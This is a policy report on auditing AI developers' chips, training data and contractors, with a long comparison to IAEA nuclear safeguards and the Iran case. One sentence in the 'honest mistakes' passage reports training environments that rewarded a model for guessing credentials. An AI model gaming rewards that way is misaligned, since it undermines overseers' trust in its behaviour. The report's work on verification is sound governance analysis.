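# Auditing the Supply Chain of AI Developers: What Cooperative Verification Can Learn About Chips, Training Data and Contractors

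## What it means to audit an AI developer's inputs

An AI developer gets most of what it needs to build its models from others. It usually rents its chips. It collects training data from the web, licenses it or buys it. The people who write and grade examples often work for outside firms. An audit of these upstream inputs checks the developer's statements about what it used, where that came from and who supplied it. A cooperating developer has agreed to such a check and gives access to the verifier, which may be an audit firm, a government body or an international inspectorate.

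Suppose a cooperating developer says it trained its newest model on 50,000 chips. It also says that the text came from the public web, publishers who licensed it and several data vendors, and that two outside firms supplied the people who wrote and graded examples. How much of this can the developer prove using only evidence held on its own premises?

A verifier can easily count chips in the developer's own building, but the chips are often in someone else's. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic was running its Claude models on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, in an Amazon data centre spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of the chips served customers. Anthropic used some for training in the evenings and paused the training by day, when customer demand rose. Anthropic presumably has logs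 of those training runs, but the buildings, the inventory and the electricity meters belong to Amazon.

The developer's records can likewise support only part of its statement about data. The developer can show the files, but nobody can tell from a vendor's file how the vendor got it. The developer also has a contract and some invoices for the two outside firms, but the firms hold the payroll records.

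### Where each input enters

Developers train a leading model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text (and often images) from an enormous collection of examples. In post-training, the developer turns the model into a usable assistant, partly with human judgements about which answers are better and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Chips do the arithmetic for both stages and for inference, which is running the finished model for customers.

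Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 shows how many suppliers can be involved in providing a developer's chips alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company leases Google-designed chips from Broadcom, has an AMD supply agreement, and buys capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. That makes eight counterparties. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it is divided among training, research and serving customers. So even a verifier with a perfect count of the chips would not know how much computing power went into a given model.

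For data, an auditor could start from a declaration like Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which Anthropic completed for the model Claude Opus 5 on the European Union's template. It covers more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and more than a billion images. The sources include public collections such as Common Crawl, pages that Anthropic's own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026, commercially licensed material, chats from users who allowed it, physical texts that Anthropic acquired, and synthetic data generated by other AI models, some of them Anthropic models not on the market. The summary describes private datasets from other third parties in a single sentence, as covering "diverse domains and content types". Developers have to name such datasets only if they are publicly known, and Anthropic answered "Not applicable".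 The entry gives no supplier, quantity or terms, so a verifier can do very little with it.

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks, called environments. An environment might be a simulated desktop with a job to do and a program that scores the attempt. A developer can write environments itself or buy them. Human workers also contribute at several stages. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that its procurement contracts set out standards for their treatment.

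| Input | What the developer can show by itself | What rests on someone else's records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | The chips and their logs | Sellers' evidence that it bought no others |
| Chips it rents | Its own job logs, contracts, invoices | The host's inventory and power use |
| Web data | The files and its crawler's logs | How outside compilers gathered public collections |
| Licensed or vendor data | The files and the contract | The vendor's sources and its right to sell |
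| Synthetic data | The files, plus the full history if its own model wrote them | The history of any outside model |
| Practice tasks | The task code and the scores | Who wrote and tested the bought ones |
| Contracted work | The contract and the delivered work | Who did the work, where, and for what pay |

### Evaluation, verification, inspection, audit

People use "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, so a developer that has passed one may appear to have passed another. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and gives a figure for training compute (computing power) as an example. "Evaluation" is any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation running it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities,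 records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance about them. An audit can include both verification and evaluation.

Inspection is narrower and means visiting a site to look at what is there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-site inspection as one of five methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines to verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The other four are accounting for declared material, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. In the example above, testing the new model for dangerous knowledge of biology is an evaluation, confirming the figure of 50,000 chips is verification, and counting racks is an inspection that helps confirm that figure.

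Brundage and colleagues use "upstream" differently from this report. They call their audits "upstream" because the developer sits upstream of the companies that build products on its models. They argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The same reasoning applies to the developer's own suppliers. If a developer's statement about its data relies on a vendor's claim, an audit of the developer is only as credible as the evidence for that claim.

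### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is a formal, signed statement that a party makes so that others can check it. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it.

Suppose a developer declares its 50,000 chips by serial number, at four sites. To test whether the declaration is correct, the verifier picks serial numbers at random and looks for those chips. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries misses every false one is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 2% of entries false and a sample of 200, that chance is a little under 2%, so an afternoon of checking can give the verifier a good deal of confidence that the list is largely correct.

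Now suppose there is a fifth site whose chips are not on the list. The verifier could check all 50,000 entries, find every one of them true, and still learn nothing about that site. Evidence that the declaration is complete has to come from outside it, such as from a seller's delivery records, an electricity bill, a satellite image, or an employee who mentions an undeclared building.

That evidence can't reveal facilities below a certain size, and nobody seems to know quite what that size is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single open-research analysis for its finding that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper notes that this shows detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest detectable facility. An undeclared dataset is harder to detect than a hidden cluster because it can sit on a few disks,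 while a cluster takes up floor space and draws power.

### Declared and undeclared uses of computing power

The most careful treatment of the two problems comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who took an IAEA framework as their starting point and adapted it. They imagine a Prover, who wants to show compliance with some rule, and a Verifier, who checks. Organisations that own or use large amounts of computing power declare both what they own and what they did with it. (When a developer rents, then, the host and the developer each have something to declare, and the Verifier can compare the two.) The Verifier has four subgoals, which they number as follows:

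- 1.A: the declared uses happened as declared, so the model really did come out of the stated data, code and computation.
- 1.B: the declared uses comply with the rules. A developer might honestly declare training data that contains forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody notices.
- 2.A: the declared clusters did no large undeclared work on the side.
- 2.B: there are no large undeclared clusters, either inside known data centres or standing alone.

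If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place, because every large use of computing power was either declared or undeclared and the subgoals cover both cases. In practice each check has some probability of catching a cheat, and a rational cheat goes for the weakest one. The chance of detection for the whole scheme is therefore roughly the lowest of the four. Checks that work 90% of the time on the first three subgoals and 20% of the time on the last give a scheme that works about 20% of the time. (Baker and colleagues add that several small violations, one under each subgoal, could add up to a large one. They suggest stricter thresholds as a buffer.)

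This is a framework for computing power, and it only partly covers the other inputs. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues state that a rule covering 90% of a leading model's training data falls within their scope, while a rule covering all of it may not, since a developer could break it with a small amount of computation. A small but important dataset from a contractor could therefore fall outside that scope. Subgoal 1.A ties a model to a file, but even more precise measurement of the file mostly could not show who wrote it, what they were paid or how it was licensed.

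### Three ways of checking

In November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The paper focuses on two governments, but these categories are just as useful for a single company, and each covers tools that other researchers have described.

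Oversight most naturally means auditors with access to read records, visit sites and question staff. Proof suggests cryptography. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party can run code on its private data and show the result, and the other party can be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data without seeing the data. A developer might use this method to prove that none of a publisher's books is in its training files. But if the developer left a dataset out, the proof would still be valid for the files that remain.

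Verifiers could check infrastructure with mechanisms in or around the hardware. Baker and colleagues describe several, including chips that log their own activity, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record power use. These are most informative about how much work the chips did. They are nearly useless for checking contracted labour, as is cryptography. A power meter can't show, for example, that a staffing firm passed the job to a subcontractor. For labour, verifiers must rely on contracts, payrolls and interviews.

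The approaches also differ in how ready they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined party could get round the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that expert opinion on hardware mechanisms for use between states ranges from achievable in two years with tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

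The same brief is fairly hopeful about what a verifier can check today or in the near future, and lists four things: the amount of computing power and its allocation to training or inference, the location of that computing power, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety testing and mitigation protocols. The case for checking computing power is strong because developers cannot do without it, it is physical and countable, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. However, the Board concedes that a developer can escape location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, likewise concludes that verification of many agreements appears possible without speculative technology, though some would need major investment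 first.

Provenance of data stands out on the UN Scientific Advisory Board's list because the brief makes no comparable argument for it and, in arguing for computing power, notes how easily people copy and share data. The entry is plausible if "provenance" means which files went into the training run, but much less so if it means where a vendor got them.

### What cooperation changes

Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of access that a cooperating company might grant an auditor, including compute records that compare declared use with logged use, interviews with staff and executives, walkthroughs of a process from start to finish, and written representations, which are signed statements by management. How much access an auditor needs depends on the level of confidence sought, and they propose four levels, called AI Assurance Levels. Gaps in the evidence can also be informative, because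 a company that cannot account for its own chips may be trying to mislead the auditor or may not know what it is doing.

An audit's timing matters as well as its depth. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao contrasts a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with current Chinese rules. Amodei would give an outside evaluator continuing access inside the lab during training. Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and annotation, but the duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public, and no independent evaluator has a standing place in the lab. An evaluator who is present during training can ask about a dataset the week it arrives, while the people who bought it still remember the purchase.

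None of this prevents honest mistakes. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of its practice environments inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and removed them from later runs. Before that discovery, a sincere declaration about those environments would have been wrong. Errors can also come from outside firms. Gray Swan, which tests how well Claude models resist attack, found that it had mislabelled results in earlier system cards. Runs marked "without thinking" had used the models' thinking mode because a default setting had changed. Anthropic had published those labels, presumably in good faith.

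Even a cooperative developer may be unable to disclose some information because it owes confidentiality to someone else. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. The figures that the model spot-checked matched the underlying data, but it had reservations about how findings were selected and pointed to two further observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that outside partners had made those observations and that describing them required third-party approval. It also considered both less serious than a related incident that it did report. That may well be right, but readers of the card cannot check.

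Auditing a developer's inputs may also require cooperation from suppliers who never agreed to the audit. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves legal and commercial barriers out of its analysis but warns that they may constrain audits before technical limits do. This seems likely for a developer that rents its chips. Anthropic's share filing describes the big cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. An auditor who asks Amazon for its inventory is therefore asking a competitor of Anthropic that is also a large shareholder in it. Anthropic has limited means of insisting. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion through 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it.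 Refusing to admit an auditor would hardly count as a material breach unless the contract already obliges Amazon to admit one.

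## How nuclear inspectors extended their reach to mines, factories and trade

Nuclear inspectors have also needed evidence from parties that never agreed to inspections, and it took them about thirty years to get formal rights to much of it. In the 1960s, the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, covered particular reactors and fuel shipments. Since 1997, states have been able to sign a protocol that also requires them to declare their uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of nuclear equipment. The later extensions came after inspectors had missed something, or when a government had unusual reasons to give them access.

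### Safeguards on single items

The early rules are in an IAEA information circular called INFCIRC/66, which dates from 1965 and took its final form in 1968. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces it with its two main successors. INFCIRC/66 applies safeguards to particular items. Suppose country A sold country B a reactor on condition that the IAEA safeguarded it. Inspectors could then visit the reactor and account for its fuel. If B built a second reactor next door by itself, inspectors had no right to enter it unless B put safeguarded material into it or volunteered it for safeguards.

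Safeguards also covered plutonium bred in the supplied reactor and anything B produced with that plutonium. B could not ship any of it abroad until the IAEA was satisfied about what would happen to it there, for example that the recipient would also keep it under safeguards. No duties applied upstream, and the definition of the facilities that inspectors could visit expressly excluded mines and ore-processing plants.

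Mines seemed unimportant partly because inspectors counted material in "effective kilograms", which weight it by how useful it is for a bomb and so give natural uranium very little weight. Plutonium counts at its full weight, uranium enriched to 1% or more at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, and natural uranium at one ten-thousandth of its weight. So one kilogram of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% (25 × 0.2² = 1) and ten tonnes of natural uranium each come to one effective kilogram. A reactor that never held, used or could produce more than one effective kilogram a year could expect no routine inspections, while one with more than 60 was open to inspectors at all times.

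### All the nuclear material in a state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, wherever it came from. The resulting "comprehensive" agreements follow a template called INFCIRC/153. The state keeps accounts of its material, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. Inspectors divide a plant into areas where they can measure everything that goes in and out. For each area, they compare the amount that should be there according to the books with the amount they find, and report the difference as "material unaccounted for", with its margin of error. If 100 kilograms went in and 60 came out, 40 should be left, so if inspectors find 38, two kilograms are unaccounted for.

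This tests correctness well but not completeness, since a secret plant has no declared books to produce a discrepancy.

Full accounting also starts fairly late in the material's life. Under paragraph 34(c), it begins when the material reaches a "composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication or for being isotopically enriched" and leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Ore does not meet that standard, and neither, generally, does ore concentrate (yellowcake), the powder that mills make from ore. Paragraph 33 rules out safeguards on mining and ore processing. Unless the purpose is specifically non-nuclear, a state must still tell the IAEA when it imports material at this early stage or exports it to a state without nuclear weapons. A country that mined its own uranium and kept it at home therefore had nothing to report until it had purified it.

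Much like nuclear inspections before they extended to mines, an AI audit misses the early steps if it starts with the files on a developer's servers, because the data has already been scraped, bought, licensed and labelled.

Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* nuclear material covered by the agreement, which on its face includes material the state has hidden. In practice, inspectors went where the declared material was. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system that was designed to focus on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

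### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq was the most important failure. It had a comprehensive agreement, and before the Gulf War inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider access rights than any ordinary agreement provides. Within months, inspectors uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, a 1940s method that most specialists considered obsolete. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not been visiting.

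The programme's upstream inputs might have revealed it. Iraq had bought centrifuge parts and expertise from European companies and recovered roughly 100 tonnes of uranium from phosphate rock at a fertiliser complex at Al Qaim. Iraq had no duty to account for that uranium as long as it remained ore concentrate. According to Baker, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led policymakers to strengthen the system greatly.

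IAEA inspectors did catch the problem in North Korea, because their samples did not match its declaration. North Korea's agreement entered into force in April 1992. The following month, its initial declaration reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples indicated several campaigns in different years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same process.

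The 90 grams of plutonium that North Korea had declared was far too little for a weapon (the IAEA's planning figure is 8 kilograms), but the true total could have been many times higher. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it believed, partly based on American satellite photographs, held undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had good evidence that the declaration was wrong but could not establish the correct figure.

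Something like americium would be very useful in AI inputs. A text file can carry a timestamp, but whoever holds the file can change it.

South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, although President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose this until March 1993. Inspectors had to establish that the country's opening inventory of enriched uranium was complete. To do this, they had to work out how much it should have had, because weighing the uranium it showed them would not reveal any it had kept back.

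The team went through years of operating records from the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, which had closed in 1990. They calculated how much uranium-235 had gone into the plant and how much had ended up in the product and the waste. At first the figures did not balance. The IAEA then did more work on the records, visited former weapons sites and talked to people who had worked in the programme. It judged the plant's output to be consistent with the uranium fed into it and found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

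Of the three cases, this one most resembles an audit of a cooperating developer. South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it and gave them wide access. The work still took about two years, and it was possible only because the plant's operators had kept their logs. South Africa had destroyed many of its documents on the weapons themselves. If an AI developer deleted its job logs every few months, auditors could not do this kind of reconstruction, however willing the developer was to help.

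### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform effort called Programme 93+2. It could take some of the new measures under existing agreements, and its governing board approved those in June 1995. Others needed new legal authority. According to the IAEA's 1997 report to its General Conference, a committee to draft that authority first met in July 1996, with representatives of 61 states. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers the history of the negotiation in three volumes, the first of which ends in 1996.

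The board approved the result, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. States that adopt it sign an Additional Protocol to their existing agreement. The IAEA describes the protocol's principal aim as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. By the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force. Another 12 had signed one without bringing it into force, including Iran, which signed in December 2003.

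Article 2 is the heart of the protocol. It sets out an expanded declaration:

| Article 2 | What the state declares | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Research that the state funds, authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf |
| a.(ii) | Operating information that would make safeguards work better | Whatever the IAEA proposes and the state accepts |
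| a.(iii) | Every building on each nuclear site | Use, contents and a map |
| a.(iv) | Manufacture of key components (Annex I) | Scale of operations at each location |
| a.(v) | Uranium mines; uranium and thorium concentration plants | Location, status, capacity and national output |
| a.(vi) | Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for full accounting | Holdings above 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 of thorium; large non-nuclear imports and exports |
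| a.(vii) | Material exempt from safeguards | Quantities, uses and, for most of it, locations |
| a.(viii) | Certain waste on which safeguards have ended | Location and any further processing |
| a.(ix) | Trade in listed equipment and materials (Annex II) | Every export; imports when the IAEA asks |
| a.(x) | Plans for the fuel cycle | The next ten years, once the authorities approve them |
| b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | "Every reasonable effort" |
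| b.(ii) | Activities near a site that may be connected with it | "Every reasonable effort", when the IAEA asks |

Under Article 2.c, the IAEA can also ask the state to clarify anything in the list.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains why the items are included. Declarations cover research without nuclear material mainly because of centrifuges, which engineers can develop to an advanced level without using any uranium. An inspector who tracked only uranium would discover that work late. States report research if success would lead to a direct application related to one of the listed nuclear processes. They don't have to report basic science, and a general description of each reported project is enough.

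The list of buildings is so thorough that Ruritania declares even a cafeteria and a visitor centre. This is meant to make it hard to hide a secret activity inside a declared site, where those running it could use the staff, equipment and services already there. The state draws the boundary of the site, but the IAEA recommends that it explain any boundary that looks odd, such as one that seems to have been moved to exclude a building.

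Annex I covers fifteen kinds of manufacture and construction, from centrifuge rotor tubes (the thin cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge) to nuclear-grade graphite, reactor control rods and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. Ruritania's graphite factory can produce 1,000 tonnes a year and runs at about 60% of capacity. The state has to declare it even though all but about ten tonnes of its graphite goes to non-nuclear customers. But a state doesn't have to declare a general ability to make any of these things if nobody is making them, so the declaration omits a factory that could produce rotor tubes but never has.

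Mines get lighter treatment. The state reports the location, status and estimated capacity of each mine, and one production figure for the whole country. The IAEA can ask for the output of a single mine, but the protocol expressly says that detailed accounting is not required. This information is mainly useful for checking consistency, and would be nearly useless for tracking the material itself. For example, if Ruritania's mines produced 250 tonnes of uranium last year, its stocks, exports and fuel production should be able to account for roughly that amount.

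Trade differs from most of the other items because two parties report on the same event. Every quarter, an exporting state reports each shipment of Annex II goods, including the name and address of the company that will use them. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the shipment, and the importing state should answer within 60 days. In the sample, Ruritania confirms that 24 control rods, listed by number, reached its power reactor. If it had replied "not received", the IAEA would have had a specific discrepancy to ask about. The check does not cover goods outside Annex II, such as the barite that Syria bought, which are shipped without a report.

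Ten-year plans help inspectors see whether a state's purchases make sense. If a state imports equipment for a kind of plant that its plans don't mention, inspectors have reason to ask why. The same comparison would work for an AI developer that orders far more chips than it needs for the data centres it says it intends to use.

### "Every reasonable effort"

According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the protocol requires a state to report research that it controls, but only to "make every reasonable effort" to provide information about certain other research. The second duty is also narrower, covering only enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain waste, which are the activities closest to making a bomb.

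States had reason to want this wording, because a government may not know what a private laser company is working on if it isn't funding the work. The IAEA accepts that a state may be unable to get some information, but the state still has to try.

AI developers are in a similar position with their second-tier suppliers. A developer can promise to name the firms it pays, but it can honestly promise only to ask those firms who they pay. A verifier can check that it asked by reading the letters it sent and the answers it got. The danger is that "we asked and they refused" becomes a routine entry. The clause would work better if the developer had to name each supplier that refused, so that a supplier that always refuses is easy to spot.

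### Access, notice and managed access

The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to sites. They must normally give the state at least 24 hours' written notice, with the reasons for the visit. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection or a check of its design, they can ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This leaves the state little time to dismantle equipment such as centrifuges.

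The IAEA's right of access is stronger at some places than at others. It can selectively visit any building on a nuclear site and any declared mine to check for undeclared activity. It can visit a component factory or a private laboratory only to resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it. If the state cannot provide access to the factory, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Once inside, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine the relevant production and shipping records. The IAEA can also ask to take environmental samples at any other location in the country, though the state may offer an alternative.

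The IAEA must give a state the chance to explain before asking for access to settle a question, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the access. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. The same rule makes sense for an AI audit, since many inconsistencies will turn out to be typing errors or two departments counting the same chips differently.

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information in the expanded declaration. Presumably states feared that every mine and machine shop would end up under the same regime as a plutonium plant. The restriction leaves the older system intact, so inspectors still account closely for the material that matters most, measuring declared nuclear material by statistical sampling. For everything further upstream, they have a description, a right to ask questions, and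 a right to visit when the answers leave inconsistencies.

I think an auditor of AI inputs could copy this arrangement for data vendors and staffing firms, which are numerous and mostly unimportant individually. It is a poor fit for chips, because they have serial numbers and random checks on them are cheap.

A state can also ask for managed access, a visit arranged so that inspectors get their answer without seeing secrets. Article 7 permits this to protect commercially sensitive information, among other things, but the arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. In another sample, the IAEA has asked about a machine-tool company 2.4 kilometres from a Ruritanian nuclear site, and the state replies that inspectors could visit if the company covered certain proprietary equipment. An AI company could similarly cover its screens while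 inspectors count racks. Covering part of a dataset would be harder if inspectors needed to know what the dataset contains.

### Reaching private firms through the state

The machine-tool company in that example has no agreement with the IAEA, and neither does the graphite maker or any mining company. The agreement is between the IAEA and the state, which provides the information and the access. The state's own laws determine how it gets private firms to comply. Some firms are willing to cooperate. Ruritania has sold three buildings at the edge of its research centre to private companies, and tells the IAEA that the new owners are prepared to meet inspectors, although their work is highly proprietary.

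A government can legally require every graphite factory to admit inspectors. A cooperating AI developer has no such power over its suppliers, as with Anthropic and Amazon. For an audit of one company, this is the biggest difference between the nuclear and AI cases, and only contracts or legislation can give inspectors the missing access.

Even states that can compel disclosure do not always agree to do so. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which parts of the protocol to accept. The UK government (2018) commits to declare component factories only if they have links with fuel-cycle operations in a state without nuclear weapons, and mines only if they produce for such a state. The British declaration is therefore designed to help inspectors understand other countries. Similarly, a big cloud company could agree to supply records about one AI customer under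 audit while keeping the rest of its business closed. Those records would be enough for many purposes, but they would not show whether the customer had rented more capacity under another name.

### The Iran deal and what happened when monitoring stopped

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers extended inspectors' reach further upstream than any previous agreement with a state that had not just lost a war. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. It also accepted monitoring of its ore concentrate for 25 years, so that the IAEA could follow uranium from the mill to the conversion plant and close the gap that paragraph 34(c) had left. For 20 years, the IAEA was to monitor the manufacture and stocks of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between sections of a rotor. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so counting these parts gives a rough limit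 on how many centrifuges a secret plant could hold. For ten years, Iran was to buy listed nuclear and dual-use goods through a procurement channel in which the other parties and the Security Council reviewed each purchase. Buying such goods outside the channel would have been a violation, whatever Iran meant to do with them.

This is probably the best nuclear model for tracking AI chips, because the monitors concentrated on a few indispensable, hard-to-make parts and followed them from the factory.

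The extra monitoring under the Iran nuclear deal lasted about five years. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures. Some cameras kept recording, with Iran holding the footage, until Iran had them removed in June 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore it. Inspectors who returned could count the rotors they were shown but could no longer tell whether Iran had made others in the meantime.

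Since then the IAEA has also lost most of its access to declared material. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, described how this happened in a report submitted on 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in September, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

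A second war began in February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. "In order to supervise, we need to inspect," Grossi said, according to JNS's *Grossi* (2026). By November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes of June 2025, and that the fate of this uranium remains uncertain. In September 2026, the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

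The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted material, but it says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". An auditor of an AI developer also needs to distinguish having looked and found nothing wrong from having been unable to look.

Iran also declared a plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Knowing that the plant exists is of some use to the IAEA, but the agency doesn't know what is inside.

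### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each, in model development and in computing power. She then asks how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing and able to build it, and whether they could do so within about a year. She takes no side in the years-long debate over whether to create an "IAEA for AI".

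She discusses three tools at length and rates how feasible each would be. A public database of open-source information rates high, since researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reporting rates medium. Under the IAEA's scheme, states report things their agreements don't require, such as trade in ore concentrate and transactions below the official thresholds, and may report more often than they have to. AI developers could likewise volunteer incident reports, known cases of misuse and the results of adversarial tests. Hardware inventory reports rate low, because they would need a central body with the power to demand them.

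These ratings are for international governance, and I doubt they carry over to a cooperating developer. Such a developer has already agreed to be checked, so an audit firm can ask for a hardware inventory in the contract and have it within weeks. An inventory from the developer's cloud host is harder to get. The mapping also has no separate categories for training data and contracted labour, so it is little help with two of the three main inputs.

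Krawec's account of how the tools fit together may be the more useful part of her study for an auditor. The IAEA compares state reports, inspectors' findings and other sources with one another, so none of them has to be very good by itself. A mine's declared capacity is only an estimate, but it becomes informative when compared with a satellite image and another country's import records.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison in their essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Ian Stewart argued more cautiously in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA model "may not be best". According to Krawec, rejections of the analogy often rest on general differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states. Some of these objections are stronger than others.

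The technological objection is that safeguards depend on a scarce, radioactive material with few uses, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, which anyone can copy. This is a strong objection to using INFCIRC/153 as a model for anything except chips. It is weaker against INFCIRC/540, much of which deals with ordinary information about an industry, such as research projects, ten-year plans, factory output and export records, rather than measurements of radioactive material. The protocol also applies to a graphite factory that sells almost everything to non-nuclear customers. But the objection does hold for data, because copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so an inventory check that would reveal missing plutonium would not reveal the copy.

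The critics can point to Iran as evidence that safeguards are hard to enforce, since neither the IAEA nor the four governments that complained in November could make it reopen its sites. But safeguards were never meant to stop anyone by force. Their stated objective in INFCIRC/153 is timely detection, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Enforcement is up to governments. An audit firm has one advantage over the IAEA, because the developer wants a favourable report from it. If the developer or its supplier refuses access, the auditor can decline to give one. That puts pressure on the developer only if customers, insurers or regulators care about the report.

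The objection about states seems to me the strongest. States sign safeguards agreements and can compel the firms on their territory, but companies build AI. Baker replies that nuclear verification already restricts companies as well as governments, and the sample declarations support him. His reply answers the objection for a treaty, but not for a voluntary audit of one developer, where nobody can compel the supplier.

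In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) separate the IAEA's work, which checks inside a state that its nuclear energy programme is civilian, from arms control, in which states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. They complain that AI thinkers move freely between the two. The IAEA's work is the better guide for auditing a developer's supply chain, since both involve following inputs through a legitimate industry rather than counting missiles.

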